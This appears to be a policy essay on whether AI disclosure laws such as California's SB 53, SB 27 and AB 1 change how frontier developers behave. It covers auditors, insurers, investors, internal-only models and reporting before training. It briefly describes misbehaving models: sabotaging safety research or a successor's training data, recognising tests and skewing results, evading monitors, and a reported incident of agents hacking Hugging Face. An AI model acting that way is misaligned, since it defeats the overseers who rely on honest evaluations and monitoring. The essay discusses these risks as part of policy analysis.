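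Companies don't always make the fixes they can afford, though. At the launch of SB 27, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, said that companies largely neglect basic safety practices because "nobody has the time" and none will risk falling behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). He had reason to stress the problem there. If he is right, publishing which companies follow these practices could help, because a company gains little from skipping a cheap safeguard if customers or officials will see that it did.

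Delaying a model costs far more than reformulating a margarine or paying the largest fine under SB 53. If a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and a new model would raise it by 10 percent, each week of delay costs about $96 million in lost revenue. The delay could cost even more if a rival releases a model in the meantime. Disclosure alone is therefore unlikely to make a company wait, unless what it has to disclose would be ruinous.

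Each developer would lose less by waiting if a rule made all its competitors wait too. SB 27 is an attempt at such a rule. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI research, set a minimum for safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving developers and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

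This is command-and-control regulation that uses disclosure to check compliance. It could do what disclosure can't, but it also adds risks. Officials could set the caps badly, and developers beyond California's reach would not have to slow down. Mowshowitz supports the bill but writes that he would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it poorly or too aggressively.

### Who could make a developer change?

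Businesses that buy access to a model have considerable power over its developer because they can take their spending elsewhere. Those that build products on a model care a lot about whether it leaks their data or fails halfway through a task, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. They are like a chemical plant's customers, who don't breathe its fumes. A standard disclosure about security or reliability could therefore lead business customers to press developers for improvements, but one about biological weapons probably could not.

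Insurers could charge careless developers more, so that developers would pay each year for a risk that may be distant. This would be easiest for ordinary losses, such as a customer's stolen data, where insurers can base prices on past claims. No such claims exist for an AI catastrophe, so an insurer might exclude those losses from its policies, and the developer would then have no premium to reduce by being careful. Comparable incident reports would help insurers set prices, which is a reason to give insurers more detail than California's anonymous yearly summary will.

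Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so investors' reactions to its safety disclosures can now affect a public share price. Alphabet and Meta have long been listed, but AI risk is a smaller part of their business. Shareholders can also sue a company that misleads them about something important to its value, whereas only the state attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The risk of such lawsuits may make Anthropic more careful about accuracy than the AI safety laws do.

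It is less clear that investors will reward safety. A company that reports its model could help design a weapon or automate AI research is also telling investors that the model is very capable, so its shares might rise. Investors also care about what a catastrophe would cost the company, which can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others. The evidence that the toxics inventory led investors to punish polluters weakened under scrutiny.

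It will take years to find out whether risk reports move Anthropic's share price. Suppose the daily change in the price, after allowing for the rest of the market, has a standard deviation of 4 percent. A 2 percent fall on the day of a report would then be well within the normal range. If reports lower the price by 2 percent on average, researchers would need about 16 of them to distinguish the effect from chance, because the standard error of the average would then be 1 percent (4 ÷ √16), half the size of the effect. At four reports a year, that would take four years, and it would only work if other important news didn't regularly fall on the same days.

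Employees may be a better audience. They understand the documents and can often tell whether the company is keeping its promises, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed one or both of the California bills, according to Mowshowitz, though one had mixed feelings about SB 27. The Pennsylvania surgeons improved partly because the figures hurt their pride, and AI researchers who read that a competitor tests its models more carefully may react similarly. But a few outspoken employees do not show what most of their colleagues think, and employees who own shares could lose money by raising an alarm. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections at little cost to the state.

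Regulators have the most direct power. White reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor models during testing, which led to its agents hacking Hugging Face. State officials had said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the lawsuit shows that the state can act without a report under that law. The suit may also make companies more cautious about what they reveal voluntarily, since a frank account of an incident could become evidence in court. A reporting duty reduces that problem by removing the option of staying silent about the incidents it covers.

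### Outside audits or self-reports?

The case for self-reporting is stronger than it may seem. The developer's own staff know its models best, and outsiders may need months to understand them as well. Auditors also need access to valuable secrets, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Trans-fat levels fell even though food companies supplied their own figures. A company that could face a lawsuit or a whistleblower has reasons to report honestly even without an audit.

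Researchers could check the trans-fat figures by testing food or blood, but people outside an AI company often have nothing comparable to test. Shen and colleagues use training data as an example. If a developer lists the datasets it used, outsiders may be able to confirm that a particular one went into the model. It is much harder to confirm that the list is complete, because they would have to know what to look for. Safety reports have the same weakness. An outsider with access to a model can repeat a published test, but can't tell from the report whether the developer ran other tests and left out the results.

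*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to the brief, even Governor Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

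California has since begun to build a supply of auditors. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to have their safety frameworks audited, which Illinois will require from 2028. AB 1 would create a stronger check than California or Illinois has now, as the comparison with SB 53 shows. The AB 1 details come from Mowshowitz and the official summary of the bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

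| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
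| Risk assessment | As the developer's own framework provides | Before internal use and before release |
| Outside check | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The state can issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer couldn't shop for a lenient one. Self-reporting most needs a check for omitted results, and these evaluators would have a better chance of noticing them because they would work inside the company.

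Evaluators embedded in an AI company could become even more lenient than restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles, who seem to have rounded an 89 up to a 90 for restaurants they visited once or twice a year. Embedded evaluators would see the same colleagues every day and might want a job at the company later. Rotating them between companies would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works. The state would also have to compete with AI companies for people who can do the job.

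Auditors can't fix a bad measurement either. If a model recognises the test, even an honest evaluator will confirm a misleading result. Checking accuracy is therefore most useful for facts such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, which models its staff used, and how many incidents it found.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a model, but a model can be dangerous before then. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models. They count models that are also available to the public, because the danger comes partly from what a model can access inside the company. A model with goals of its own could tamper with safety research, put weaknesses into code, or corrupt its successor's training data.

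They propose that developers disclose, among other things,

- what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews
- whether models typically work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction
- which uses they prohibit
- whether they have tried to make a model fool its monitors
- roughly how many employees have access.

Readers could compare some of these figures across companies. The figures describe exposure to danger, not harm, but a company that reviews 90 percent of changes has more chances to catch a problem than one that reviews 10 percent. They would still need a common definition, since a reviewer who glances at 500 changes an hour has not usefully reviewed them.

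Reporting on internal models also requires a different timetable. If a report is due when a model comes out, safety staff have to write it during their busiest weeks, while everyone else waits for them. A model the company never releases may get no public report. Quarterly reports would avoid both problems. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar schedule for benchmark results, which developers would report after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

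The drawback is that a developer may start using a new model weeks before its next report, leaving readers to rely on the assessment of an older one. That is reasonable if safeguards have some margin. Suppose a developer's safeguards would still be adequate for a model six months more advanced than the last one it assessed. With quarterly reports, its newest model should be at most about three months ahead. If progress doubles in speed, the newest model could be ahead by what used to be six months of progress, which would use up the whole margin. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace on well-defined tasks suggests that quarterly reports may already be too infrequent.

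A release report still has the advantage of arriving when customers are deciding whether to use the model. Developers could publish a short account of tests and restrictions at release, and report on their internal use of models and overall risk every month or quarter. This would also make the release less rushed.

### Telling people before training starts

Belfield (2025) proposes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that developers share information even earlier. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate. Belfield would have them state in advance when training will start and finish, how much computing power it will take, what kinds of data they will use, how capable they expect the model to be, and who will test it and for how long. Officials and evaluators could then prepare,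 and later compare the plan with what the company did.

These figures are also easy to check for accuracy because they have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a company says it will train a model for 60 days on 100,000 chips that each average 400 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If it reports a total of 5 × 10²⁵, a quarter as much, someone should ask why. A dishonest company could make all the figures agree, but it would then have to keep them consistent with its electricity use and chip purchases too.

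Early disclosure can't reveal dangers that appear unexpectedly during training. Belfield acknowledges that predictions will sometimes be wrong and also wants companies to explain how they will watch for surprises.

### Duties for companies or for models?

Most AI safety laws impose duties when a model crosses a threshold of computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the trigger should instead be a characteristic of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

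Computing power used in training has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newer models also perform better when they have more time to work on a question, which adds nothing to the training total. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power that one model uses to write training data for another, since either could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

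If a law's duties instead began when a model showed a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Under a company-wide duty, a developer would have to report even if it found nothing. Such a duty could also cover dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or poor vetting of new staff.

Banks face this kind of regulation because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can spread to others. Drug regulators approve individual products, and a pill usually doesn't become riskier because of what its maker does next. AI developers resemble banks in this respect because one model may train, test or guard the next.

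A spending threshold has weaknesses too. A company could move research into a partner firm, and a developer that spends less than $1 billion could still build a dangerous model. AB 1 uses a computing threshold to decide which models count as frontier and a spending threshold to decide which companies have the strongest duties.

### Secrets, security, racing and paperwork

Developers object that detailed disclosure would give away trade secrets. Competitors can use a published training date to predict when a new model will arrive, and may be able to infer a company's strategy from the share of computing power it uses internally. Belfield accepts that such harms are real and would weigh them against the public benefit. Charnock and colleagues propose rounded figures, delayed publication, and fuller reports to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. These measures seem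 adequate for most business secrets, which lose value quickly anyway. Belfield also notes allegations that some secrecy about training data is meant to keep copyright owners from finding evidence for a lawsuit.

The security objection is stronger. A precise description of a company's defences would help someone trying to steal a model, and a misaligned model that learned how its monitors work might evade them more easily. Belfield would have companies say publicly whether their security meets their commitments, and give governments the details. Readers would learn little from the public statement, but it is hard to see how they could safely be told more about security.

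Disclosure could also speed up the race it is meant to make safer. If one company reveals that it has moved a large share of its computing power to automated AI research, its rivals may do the same. This fear is reasonable because firms do learn from one another's disclosures, as fracking operators did when competitors disclosed their chemicals. Charnock and colleagues would send the most sensitive figures only to regulators or trusted outsiders. SB 27 would publish them, but it would also cap automated AI research, which would limit how far rivals could follow.

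The cost of paperwork is the easiest objection to answer, at least for the largest companies. Belfield argues that companies planning a huge training run already know its dates, cost and testing plan, and that writing them down costs very little compared with the run itself. Safety researchers' time is scarcer than money, which is a better reason to keep reports short and separate from releases. Some people also object that such rules favour the big companies and so amount to regulatory capture. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier developers and would put them at a disadvantage.

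The usual answer to concerns about secrets, security and racing is to tell the government and not the public. But this can remove the pressure that makes disclosure work. American industrial sites, for example, cut their greenhouse gas emissions only after the EPA made the figures public. The more a law keeps from the public, the more power the officials who receive the information need. Confidential reports are more likely to have an effect if those officials can order a company to contain an incident, as AB 1 would allow.

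### Is publication worth having if firms don't change?

Supporters argue that reporting is worthwhile even if no developer changes its practices immediately. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, want it to make people aware of new risks, spread better safety practices between companies, and show governments what they need to regulate. Much of the information reported would not be public. Governments would receive details of models in development, while other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute their own information to receive anyone else's, which gives them a reason to take part.

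Singer and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence in the meantime.

The older laws offer some support for this. States used the toxics inventory to set goals for cutting pollution, and under the trans-fat labeling rule, large companies showed that they could do without partially hydrogenated oil before the FDA banned it. In both cases, disclosure helped people who were already willing and able to make rules.

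Critics think governments often stop at disclosure. Shen and colleagues summarise an argument by Guha and co-authors, who call the gap between AI rules and their purpose a "regulatory alignment problem". Disclosure may be feasible and cheap to adopt without giving consumers any protection they can act on. This is a serious charge because that low cost also makes disclosure attractive to legislators who want to be seen to act. Shen and colleagues also cite the concern that transparency can serve large technology companies by creating an illusion of change.

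Their own criticism is more specific. They identify three gaps in the rules on training data:

- **Specification:** what a law requires companies to publish doesn't serve its stated purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model used their work needs to be able to search the dataset, and a general description of it won't help.
- **Enforcement:** nobody can make sure that the disclosures are accurate.
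- **Impact:** companies can publish everything the law requires without changing what they do.

SB 53 has all three gaps too. Developers choose their own tests, the state has no routine way to verify the results, and there is little sign so far that the duty to publish has made models safer. These are reasons to improve disclosure laws more than reasons to go without them. AB 1's evaluators address the enforcement gap directly, and the state's proposed baseline standards address the specification gap. The impact gap is harder to close because it depends on whether anyone with power over a developer acts on what they learn.

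The supporters can take only partial comfort from SB 53's first year. California is strengthening the law quickly, as they hoped. But according to Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1, it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold, and much of what the public knows about them came from companies that volunteered the information. So the evidence that prompted legislators to act came largely from outside the law they had written to collect it. If AB 1 passes, developers will have to report such incidents within 24 hours, and officials will be able to see how many of them companies would not have disclosed voluntarily.
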